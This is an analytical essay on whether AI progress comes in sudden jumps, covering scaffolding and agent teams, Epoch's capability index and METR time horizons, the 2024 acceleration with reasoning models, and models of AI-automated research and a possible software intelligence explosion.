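Teams look more promising when the compute budget is very large. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs and proves that they work. It splits each problem into parts and shares progress among its agents. Giving one team more compute was better than starting a second team until the first had made about 1,200 model calls. For an agent working in sequence, that point came after about 22 calls. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that several separate teams did better than one big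 team or the same number of agents working alone. Their advantage over lone agents grew with the compute budget, although someone still had to identify the best team's answer.

A company with enough computers can go from ten agents to a thousand in a day. If the task is easy to divide among agents and has a reliable test of success, spending more can bring a sudden gain without a new model. For other tasks, most of the extra agents may be wasted. When Nadgir and colleagues let Codex run one, three, six or nine extra agents at once, it scored 94.9, 97.4, 92.3 and 97.4 percent, with no clear trend.

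### Unused ability, or an early look at the next model?

People who expect scaffolding to produce sudden jumps think each model has unused ability. On this view, a company could release a model, test it for months, and then find that software written by someone outside the company had made it much more capable. Others think these gains are small and temporary, because developers soon build them into the next model.

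Scores on SWE-bench, an older software test, mostly support the second view. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that GPT-4o scored between 23.2 and 38.8 percent depending on the scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 33.6 and 53.6 percent, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 between 73.2 and 77.6 percent. The lowest Opus score was almost 20 points above Sonnet's highest. A scaffold with about 100 lines of code reached 76.8 percent, nearly matching a far more elaborate one.

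The narrowing is a little misleading, because the newer models had fewer failures left to fix. Switching from the worst scaffold to the best removed 20 percent of GPT-4o's failures, 30 percent of Sonnet's and 16 percent of Opus's.

Developers train models to do things that once required a scaffold. Chain of thought began as a prompting technique, and developers now train models to reason this way without being asked. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's model performs well across different scaffolds because it was trained on many kinds of tools and instructions. Training can also make a model depend on one scaffold. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Opus 4.5 performed 20.5 percent better in its developer's own framework than in a general one, though the comparison covered only ten scenarios.

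A scaffold delivers a gain early, and when developers absorb that gain into the next model, it becomes cheaper and more widely available. Zhang and colleagues also argue that some parts of a scaffold can't move into the model. However good the model is, it can't learn that a program paid out €32 unless some software runs the program and reports the result. This is a good argument for keeping the basic loop, but not for the advisors, actors and raters that people add to it.

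The LDB results suggest another way scaffolding could produce a jump. The same debugging method added 0.6 points for StarCoder, 6.1 for CodeLlama, 9.1 for GPT-3.5 and 2.4 for GPT-4, although GPT-4 might have gained more if a better model than GPT-3.5 had done the debugging. The gain is largest for models of middling ability, because weaker models can't understand their own errors and stronger ones have few left to correct. Similarly, a small improvement in reliability matters most when a model is close to finishing a 100-step task.

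The jump may therefore come when a new model is put into an old scaffold. AutoGPT, which put GPT-4 in a loop that set its own subtasks, was the most popular new project on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2023. Agents that researchers tested that year could find a password in a set of files but couldn't create a Bitcoin wallet. Similar loops now complete long software projects, mainly because the models inside them are better.

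The next big gain from scaffolding alone probably won't come in coding, where so many people have already looked for one. Models are more likely to have a lot of unused ability in fields where nobody has yet connected a strong model to the right tools and a good way to check its work. The first decent scaffold in such a field could produce a sudden improvement, as it did for the chemistry robot, and testing the model by itself wouldn't reveal this potential beforehand.

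## Do the measurements up to late 2026 show jumps?

If larger training runs or better scaffolding produce jumps, the jumps should appear in measurements that cover several years. Few tests last that long. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Two measures avoid this problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and METR's time horizons measure ability by the length of the tasks an AI can complete. Both rose faster after reasoning models arrived in late 2024, but neither shows anything close to a ten-year jump.

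### One scale from many tests

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, publishes the index. It now draws on more than fifty benchmarks, according to a dashboard by Globaia. Epoch spells out the approach for a related index of mathematics tests in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

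where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all these values together, choosing the ones that best match the models' actual results. It then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

This lets Epoch compare models that were never given the same test. If an old model scores 60 percent on an easy test and a new one scores 50 percent on a hard test, a direct comparison of the scores means little. But models from the years between have been given both tests, and their results show how much harder the second one is.

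In Epoch's September 2026 data, the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without built-in reasoning. For scale, GPT-5 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. The scores are not exact; Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

A single number can also hide a jump in one field. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the overall index with 166, it scored 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A large advance in one subject could therefore move the index by only a few points. The index also leaves out speed. OpenAI reports that in simulations of office work on a computer, Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per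 task, while its predecessor scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes.

Some scores partly reflect the work of a model other than the one named. When Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, evaluated Claude Fable 5 on its own index, safety filters sent about 8 percent of the tasks to an older model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A company that loosens such filters could raise a model's score without improving the model.

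### Measuring ability by task length

METR's measure has more natural units. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each one takes them.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks several times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the agent's chance of success falling as the human time rises.
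4. The point where the curve crosses 50 percent is the agent's time horizon.

A horizon of two hours means that the agent completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent itself may need only ten minutes. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, at about 50 minutes, and found that the best horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. Globaia's dashboard now gives a doubling time of four months, which means the horizon grows eightfold in a year rather than about 3.3-fold.

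METR's estimates become less precise as models improve, because few of its tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 98 hours. The top of that range is about 16 times the bottom, or four doublings. At four months per doubling, a model could jump ahead by a year's worth of progress and METR might not be able to detect it.

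### The change of pace in 2024

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before giving an answer. In an April 2026 study, Epoch tested whether progress sped up around the time of that release, using the index, METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling is a straight line), a collection of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

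Since a flexible enough curve can fit almost any past data, Epoch judged eight kinds of curve by their forecasts. It fitted each one to the early data, checked its predictions for the following months, then added one more observation and repeated. The candidates included a single straight line, two separate lines for reasoning and other models, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

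On three of the four measures, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started higher than the old trend and then improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single line predicted best, with no change of pace. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained them for. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so Epoch could easily have missed a change.

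The index shows how much of the gain over the old trend came from a one-time step and how much from a lasting change of slope. On September 12, 2024, the trend line for older models stood at 132.6, and the line for reasoning models began at 137.3, a step equal to nearly nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 9, 2026, the new line had reached 162.0, while the old one would have reached 143.7 if it had continued. Of the 18.2 points between them, 4.7 came from the step and 13.5 from the steeper slope.

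AI Impacts' measure counts only jumps in level, so by that measure the biggest break in the series is worth less than a year of progress. The change of slope mattered about three times as much, but it would have been hard to see at first, because three months after o1-mini the steeper slope had added only about two points, less than the margin of error.

Epoch isn't certain that growth changed abruptly, because several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines on individual measures. The data therefore don't rule out a gradual speedup. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which used data back to December 2021, put the change in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, when growth rose from about 8 points a year to 15. That analysis found a smaller change in METR's time horizons, a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time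 to five months. The estimates agree better on the current pace. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave 15.5 points a year in December 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 13 to 18.

The cause is also unclear. Developers introduced reasoning at about the same time as they began using much more compute for each answer and relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, as in programming and mathematics. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on those two subjects, so progress in other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

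### Was the November 2026 record a jump?

In November 2026, the record rose from 169 for GPT-6 Astra to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to the November 11 issue of Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6 Astra was out by September 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated November 9, so the gain took about 65 days. At the trend of 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take a little over four months, so the new record is about two months further ahead of the trend than the last one was.

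GPT-6 Astra was itself ahead of the trend, as a comparison with Epoch's line shows. Epoch fitted the line to record-setting models up to June 2026 and extended it from there:

| Model | Release | Score | Trend line | Ahead or behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 | Less than 1 month behind |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | On the line |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | About 1 month ahead |
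| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | Less than 1 month ahead |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 5, 2026 | 169 | 165.4 | About 3 months ahead |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | About 5 months ahead |

None of the 13 models used to fit the trend line was much more than two points from it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored six points above the line, just outside the 90 percent interval for the next record (164.4 to 173.9). That was surprisingly high, but a ten-year discontinuity would have required a gain of more than 140 points.

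Part of the surprise comes from how Epoch updates the index. New results change the fit, which changes the scores of models already on the list. GPT-6 Astra first appeared at 166 and later rose to 169. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 164 to 166 by late October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied it. The last two rows of the table therefore compare November scores with a September trend line. If the revisions also added three points to Claude Fable 5.2's score, it was about two and a half months ahead of the trend rather than five.

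A single discovery that only one company had made probably doesn't explain the record, either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record by November 17.

Two high scores in a row could be chance, a one-time step, or the start of a steeper slope. From Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2, the record rose at about 27 points a year, nearly twice the earlier pace, but five months is too short to establish a new trend. If the November scores were chance, the best model in May 2027 should be back near the old line, at about 175. If they were a one-time step, the record should be about 181, and if the faster pace continues, it should be about 188. With errors of about three points either way, Epoch could probably tell chance from a faster pace by then, but a one-time step might take longer to identify.

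### Why single tests look more sudden

Scores on individual tests have risen much more steeply than the index. In early 2025, the best model scored 8 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields (Phan and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. That model was allowed to use tools, so scaffolding accounts for some of the increase. The starting score was also low by design, because the exam's makers removed questions that the leading models of the time could already answer.

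Even without these complications, the score would have risen unevenly. A test score can't go below zero or above 100 percent, so steady growth in ability produces an S-shaped curve. In Epoch's formula, the score hardly moves while θ is far below the difficulty of the questions, climbs quickly when the two are close, and flattens when few questions are left to get right. If ability had grown at a constant rate over those 22 months, and all the questions were equally difficult, the exam score would have gone from 8 percent to 17, 33, 55 and 74 percent at equal intervals. Two more intervals would bring it to 87 and then 94 percent. Progress would appear to accelerate over the first three scores and slow over the last three.

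Real tests contain both easy and hard questions, so scores rise more gradually as models improve. Scores rise fastest on tests where most tasks are about equally hard. *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, may be one such test. Mantell and Stewart report that top models had trouble winning it at first, but six months later won more than nine in ten games at its basic difficulty. At a higher difficulty, the same improvement in play would show up later.

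The index removes the S-shape, but its straight line depends on the choice of scale. In the formula, each unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount. With a = 1, one more unit turns odds of 1 to 1 into 2.7 to 1, and the next turns them into 7.4 to 1. The same progress is linear in ability and exponential in odds, and neither scale measures how useful a model is. The index helps detect breaks from an earlier trend, but a straight line on it doesn't mean AI's effects on the world are growing at a constant rate.

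### The "jolting technologies" hypothesis

Some writers argue that AI progress is accelerating at an increasing rate. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) calls this a "jolt" and defines it using the third derivative of capability, C. The first derivative is how fast C grows, the second is how fast that growth speeds up, and the third, C‴, is how fast that acceleration increases. Orban divides C‴ by the current level of capability, so that J = C‴ ÷ C, and treats a J that stays above zero as evidence of a jolt.

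Orban tested the method only on simulated data. The software detected 95 percent of simulated jolts when the data had little random noise and 85 percent when it had a lot. It also reported a jolt in 5 to 15 percent of cases where there was none. These results show that the software can recognize the patterns Orban built into the data, but he says the hypothesis still needs testing on real measurements.

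A more basic problem with the definition is that ordinary exponential growth passes the test. If C = e^(kt), then J = k³, which is always positive, even though the doubling time never changes. A bounded benchmark also passes while its score is below about 21 percent, because the bottom of an S-curve bends upward in the same way. Humanity's Last Exam would therefore have counted as a jolt in early 2025 even if models' underlying ability was rising in a straight line.

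Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative doesn't guarantee shorter doubling times, and proposes a second measure, C‴ × C ÷ (C′ × C″). It equals 1 for any exponential and 3 for the hyperbola described earlier, whose doubling times keep shrinking. A value well above 1 would therefore be more informative than a positive J.

Either measure would be hard to apply to the existing data. The simplest estimate of a third derivative uses four equally spaced scores: s₄ − 3s₃ + 3s₂ − s₁. If each score has an independent error of two points, the errors combine to about nine points, while the subtractions remove most of the signal. Smoothing helps when there are hundreds of observations, but Epoch had only 13 record-setting reasoning models. Epoch tested whether the slope had changed, which is an easier question, and still couldn't determine the shape of the acceleration.

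The answer would also depend on the scale. J is positive for METR's horizons whenever they double at a steady rate, and zero for a straight line on Epoch's index. The hypothesis could still be true, but nobody has yet shown it with real data.

### Peak ability and reliable ability

Most of these measures show what the best models can do on hard problems. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues (2026), measures how often models fail on easy ones. The Google researchers started with questions that at least one model had gotten wrong and built a set of 544 that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and slightly different versions of each question, those models averaged 86 percent.

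The two results are compatible. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets through five tries without a mistake about 86 percent of the time. The 86 percent figure matters more to someone who wants to leave the model unsupervised. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. The methods that raised scores on hard mathematics may therefore leave some simple weaknesses in place, and AI may be able to do a task well before it can do it dependably.

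Tasks with less clear-cut answers show a similar gap. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from their own organization, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. Hong tested the two new record holders in November, and neither met Epoch's standard for its employees.

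Hong and colleagues suggest why models' benchmark results are ahead of their performance on such tasks. Test makers usually choose questions that separate new models from old ones, and prefer questions that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes also train their models for the test. In ordinary work, the model has to find out what matters, use several tools and deal with details that nobody wrote down. If these skills are improving steadily, the score of 65 percent will keep rising until a model meets the employee standard. If they depend on a kind of learning that current training doesn't provide, as Ng believes, the index could keep climbing by 14 points a year while the best models remain below that standard.

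## Could AI that does AI research turn gradual gains into a rapid rise?

The trends on Epoch's index and in METR's time horizons began when people did nearly all AI research. As AI takes over more of that work, the pace of progress depends partly on how good AI already is, because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. This research feedback loop only requires models to keep improving at work that researchers already do, not a new kind of algorithm like the one Byrnes expects.

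### One turn of the loop

An AI company that wants a better model goes through roughly these steps:

1. Researchers choose a problem and think of a possible improvement, such as a better way to select training data.
2. Someone writes the code, prepares the data and fixes the bugs.
3. The company tests the idea in small training runs, and someone watches the runs for faults.
4. Researchers analyze the results, drop most of the ideas and use the rest in the next large training run.
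5. The new model can do more of this work than the old one could, so the next turn takes less time.

So far, agents have mostly taken over the middle of this process. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own researchers, found that in January their agents mainly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August the agents were also giving much more technical help and monitoring many more training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their output. Some teams held office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments, but attendance fell and one team stopped holding them.

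By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Researchers who ran experiments were also running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. These figures measure activity rather than progress. OpenAI's compute had also grown, which would probably have led to more experiments anyway.

Success rates are more informative. In OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs finished models for users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents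 ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports daily bills of up to $23,000.

Agents need more supervision on longer tasks. According to the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### Why most of the speed-up comes at the end

Suppose AI does a share f of the work 100 times faster, and people do the rest at the old speed. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − f) + f ÷ 100, so

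speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ 100)

| Share of the work AI does (f) | Speed-up | Share of the remaining time that goes to human work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 99% |
| 80% | 4.8 times | 96% |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 92% |
| 95% | 17 times | 84% |
| 99% | 50 times | 50% |
| 100% | 100 times | 0% |

If AI starts out doing half of the research work and takes over another tenth of the total each year, research goes from 2.0 times its original speed to 2.5, 3.3, 4.8, 9.2 and then 100 times. By AI Impacts' measure, the last step is a discontinuity of about 50 years if we treat the past trend as linear, or about five years if we treat it as exponential, even though AI's share of the work grows no faster that year than in the others.

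This is a jump in the speed of research, which determines how steeply capability rises. Capability itself would bend sharply upward without a break.

However, f may not rise at a constant rate, because the last tasks are probably the hardest to automate. If f follows the S-shaped curve in Epoch's formula, the odds, f ÷ (1 − f), grow exponentially. When AI does its share almost instantly, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − f). This equals 1 plus the odds, so the speed-up soon grows exponentially too, with no sudden rise at the end.

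OpenAI's figures can illustrate this if we treat the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks as f. That rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, a 2.9-fold increase in the odds of success. If the odds kept rising at that pace, f would reach 71, 87 and then 95 percent at seven-month intervals. Research speed, which would be 1.3 times the original in March and 1.8 times in October, would rise to 3.3, 7.4 and then 17 times. That would be very fast, but each of the later steps would multiply research speed by about the same factor as the one before.

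The success rate isn't f, because researchers presumably give agents the tasks that suit them and keep many of the others, and someone has to check the results. An average can also hide the slowest part of a project. Suppose half of a project is monitoring training runs and half is writing inference code, and agents do 79 percent of the monitoring and 25 percent of the coding 100 times faster. The project goes only about twice as fast, and writing the inference code takes up more than three-quarters of the time the project still takes.

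### The returns parameter

The formula above treats research as a job of fixed size, but research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. The loop can keep accelerating by itself only if AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty.

The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Quality here means efficiency, so doubling it halves the compute needed for the same result. Cumulative effort is all the research anyone has done so far. If r is 2, doubling that total makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, the total has to quadruple for software to become twice as efficient.

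Now suppose AI does all the research, and the company never gets another chip. Each time its software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the previous one. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2:

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes six months | Ten doublings, if the first takes one month |
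|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | About 510 years | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 years | 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3 years | 6 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 20 months | 3 months |

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and growth is hyperbolic. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and when r is below 1, growth slows. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the acceleration would eventually end even if r were high.

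In the first year, the starting speed matters just as much as whether r is above 1, though people who argue over r sometimes overlook it. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes longer than the last, but software still becomes 32 times more efficient in ten months. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, the same gain takes two years.

### What is r?

Nobody knows whether r is above or below 1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show how to estimate it. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

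They also collect the data needed for a rough estimate of r. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the stock of chips grew about 3.3-fold. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model, so research effort, weighted by cost, roughly tripled each year. If software efficiency also tripled, as one well-known estimate suggests, r is 1.0. But estimates of efficiency growth for large models range from 2.5-fold a year, counting only the main stage of training, to tenfold a year for the whole process, which puts r anywhere from 0.8 to 2.1.

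*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reviews estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. In all three fields, r has a good chance of being above 1, but it could also be well below 1. The post especially criticizes how researchers measure effort. Many count published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields and academic work that the companies used. If the real effort grew faster than the number of papers, the true r is lower than the estimate. The post recommends experiments designed to measure the returns directly.

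### Davidson's models

In 2023, Tom Davidson built the research loop into a larger model of AI progress, the source of his three-year forecast for going from 20 percent of human jobs to all of them. The model makes these assumptions:

- An AI's ability depends on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better software.
- An AI that can do every job needs between 10 and a billion times as much effective compute as one that can do 20 percent of them, most likely about 10,000 times.
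- Once investors realize how important AI is, they spend far more on it.
- AI gradually takes over research on both software and chips, but the tasks it can't yet do hold back the rest.

Davidson's median forecast was full automation in about 2043, followed by superintelligence within 1 to 12 months. A simple calculation shows why the second step could be so short. If 20,000 people work on AI software and its efficiency doubles every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson guessed that research would be 100 times harder by the time of AGI, so a doubling would take 4 million researcher-years. But training an AI takes so much more compute than running it that the developer could run perhaps 100 million copies. If they could all work usefully at the same time, they would do 4 million years of work in about two weeks. Davidson's own rough estimate for a doubling was a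 month.

In the model, investors recognize AI's importance around 2034, but they have already done so. This suggests that the model's dates are too late, but it is little evidence of how fast the final stretch would be. Changing a single assumption in the model usually moves the date of AGI without removing the acceleration, although Davidson's "conservative" settings do remove it.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked the narrower question of what better software would achieve without more hardware if AI could do all AI research. From evidence on past returns to AI research, they concluded that AI improving its own software could overcome diminishing returns and make progress keep accelerating. They considered two obstacles, the months it takes to train a new model and the compute needed to test ideas, and found possible ways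 around both.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gave a probability of about 60 percent that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a factor of about 1,000, or ten doublings. In the table above, software doubles ten times within a year if the first doubling takes a month and r is at least 1, but not if the first doubling takes six months, even at an r of 2. Davidson and Houlden's forecast therefore depends heavily on how much faster research becomes when it is fully automated, which nobody has been able to observe.

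If companies keep buying chips, growth can be fast even with modest returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that AI's total research effort is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4 percent. The 25-fold growth is a tenfold gain from more efficient models multiplied by a 2.5-fold gain from more chips. At these rates, AI adds about 4 percent to total research effort a year before it matches all human researchers, and a year after, it contributes about 24 times as much as they do. AI's effort grows at the same rate throughout, but the total barely changes until AI is close to matching humans, then rises 13-fold in the year after it does. Thirteen times the effort may still produce much less than 13 times as much discovery.

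### Is the loop already speeding up progress?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did over the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its competitors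 tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

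If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the argument in three steps:

1. Progress comes from both training compute and better software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
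2. Better software comes from both labor and experiments. If the two are equally important and compute for experiments grows no faster, researchers' labor must become 4 to 9 times as productive (the square of 2 to 3).
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace, the gain in productivity must keep growing, and by now may have to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold, which fits surprisingly well, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026), in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample and vague questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. A tenfold gain also seems high next to OpenAI's data. By the bottleneck formula, AI would have to do 91 percent of researchers' work 100 times faster to reach that gain. OpenAI's agents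 fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they attempt alone, though people may still save a lot of time by working with them.

Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. But a doubled pace doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, which Cunningham and colleagues define as continuing without any growth in staff or compute. To test for this, they multiply r by two other quantities, how strongly research effort responds to better AI and how strongly AI capability responds to better software. The product must be above 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

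By their rough estimate, each extra point on Epoch's index must therefore make AI research 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports suggest that the real figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. At 14 points a year, a year of progress would make research 3.3 times as productive, short of the 7.1 times required. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold using a reproduction number, like the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces in a reactor. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the equivalent number for AI research is about 0.6.

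So in September the loop seemed to be speeding up progress, but not enough to sustain an acceleration on its own. Cunningham and colleagues find that the 9 percent figure has been rising, though, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. That could happen without an AI system reaching any particular level of intelligence. The change would be hard to spot while staff and compute are still growing, because those speed up progress too.

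### Compute for experiments

Even a million brilliant researchers need computers to test their ideas. How much this limits them depends on whether they can make up for scarce compute with more thought. Economists describe this with a parameter called ρ. Suppose labor (L) and compute for experiments (E) are equally important, and both start at 1. Research output is then

(½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

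As ρ approaches 0, this becomes the square root of L × E, which is Cotra's assumption. With 100 times as much labor, research then increases tenfold. Davidson's 2023 model set ρ to −0.5, based on similar cases elsewhere in the economy. With that value, 100 times as much labor produces only 3.3 times as much research, and unlimited labor produces four times as much.

The choice changes what METR's finding means. If software research at Anthropic is going two to three times as fast as before, a ρ of −0.5 implies that the researchers' labor is already 6 to 42 times as productive, and that research could never go more than four times as fast as before without more compute. The finding would then suggest that much of the speedup the loop can produce without more compute has already happened. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this problem, but according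 to Cunningham and colleagues, attempts to measure how well labor can replace compute have been inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson answer that a company's effective supply of compute can grow even if its hardware doesn't. If better software halves the compute needed to run both AI researchers and their experiments, L and E both double, and so does research output, whatever the value of ρ. This works only if small experiments are good enough. If researchers have to test every idea on a model as large as the latest one, the experiments grow along with the models and the gain disappears. The Delphi developers forecast a large model's loss with 300 times less compute, which shows that small experiments can be very informative about some things. Abilities that appear only in large models are harder to study this way.

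The time experiments take can also be a bottleneck. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulates researchers who differ in how well they choose ideas to test but wait equally long for the results. An ordinary researcher picks the best available idea 10 percent of the time and a superintelligent one 90 percent of the time, and both otherwise choose at random. If one idea in ten works, their success rates per test are 19 and 91 percent. If each test is a three-month training run, the ordinary researcher needs about 16 months per success, and the superintelligent one a little over three.

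In this model, the superintelligent researcher's advantage can never exceed ninefold (90 ÷ 10), however rare good ideas are. That ceiling comes from the assumed skill levels, not from a measurement of what intelligence can do. More usefully, the model shows that the length of a test sets a minimum time for progress. Even a researcher who always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time in a simulated physical field, where each test took 100 units, but only 9.4 in a digital one, where each took one. AI research is mostly digital, so slow tests would limit it much less than they would drug development or robotics. Long training runs are the main exception, and better software can shorten them.

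### Engineering and judgment

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to speed up the engineering enormously but doubts that this will lead to superintelligence. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that within a few years models will be better than any human at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips together. Agents can improve this kind of code quickly because its speed is easy to measure. But Lambert doesn't think faster experiments will make the models very different in nature. He expects companies to capture most of the easy efficiency gains within a few years.

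Cunningham and colleagues explain how such gains could produce a temporary "growth spurt". If a program already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency. Similarly, if a model spends half its compute on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it can't, perfecting the first only doubles the model's overall efficiency. Research would speed up for a while and then slow down again as it approached these limits.

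However, Lambert's own forecast allows for more than a spurt of progress. He thinks AI could automate research on pretraining (the main stage of training) in two to three years, at least for choosing data and designing models of the current kind. Such work produced much of AI's past progress. If agents make experiments far easier to set up, people can also try many more ideas, including unusual ones they wouldn't have had time for before.

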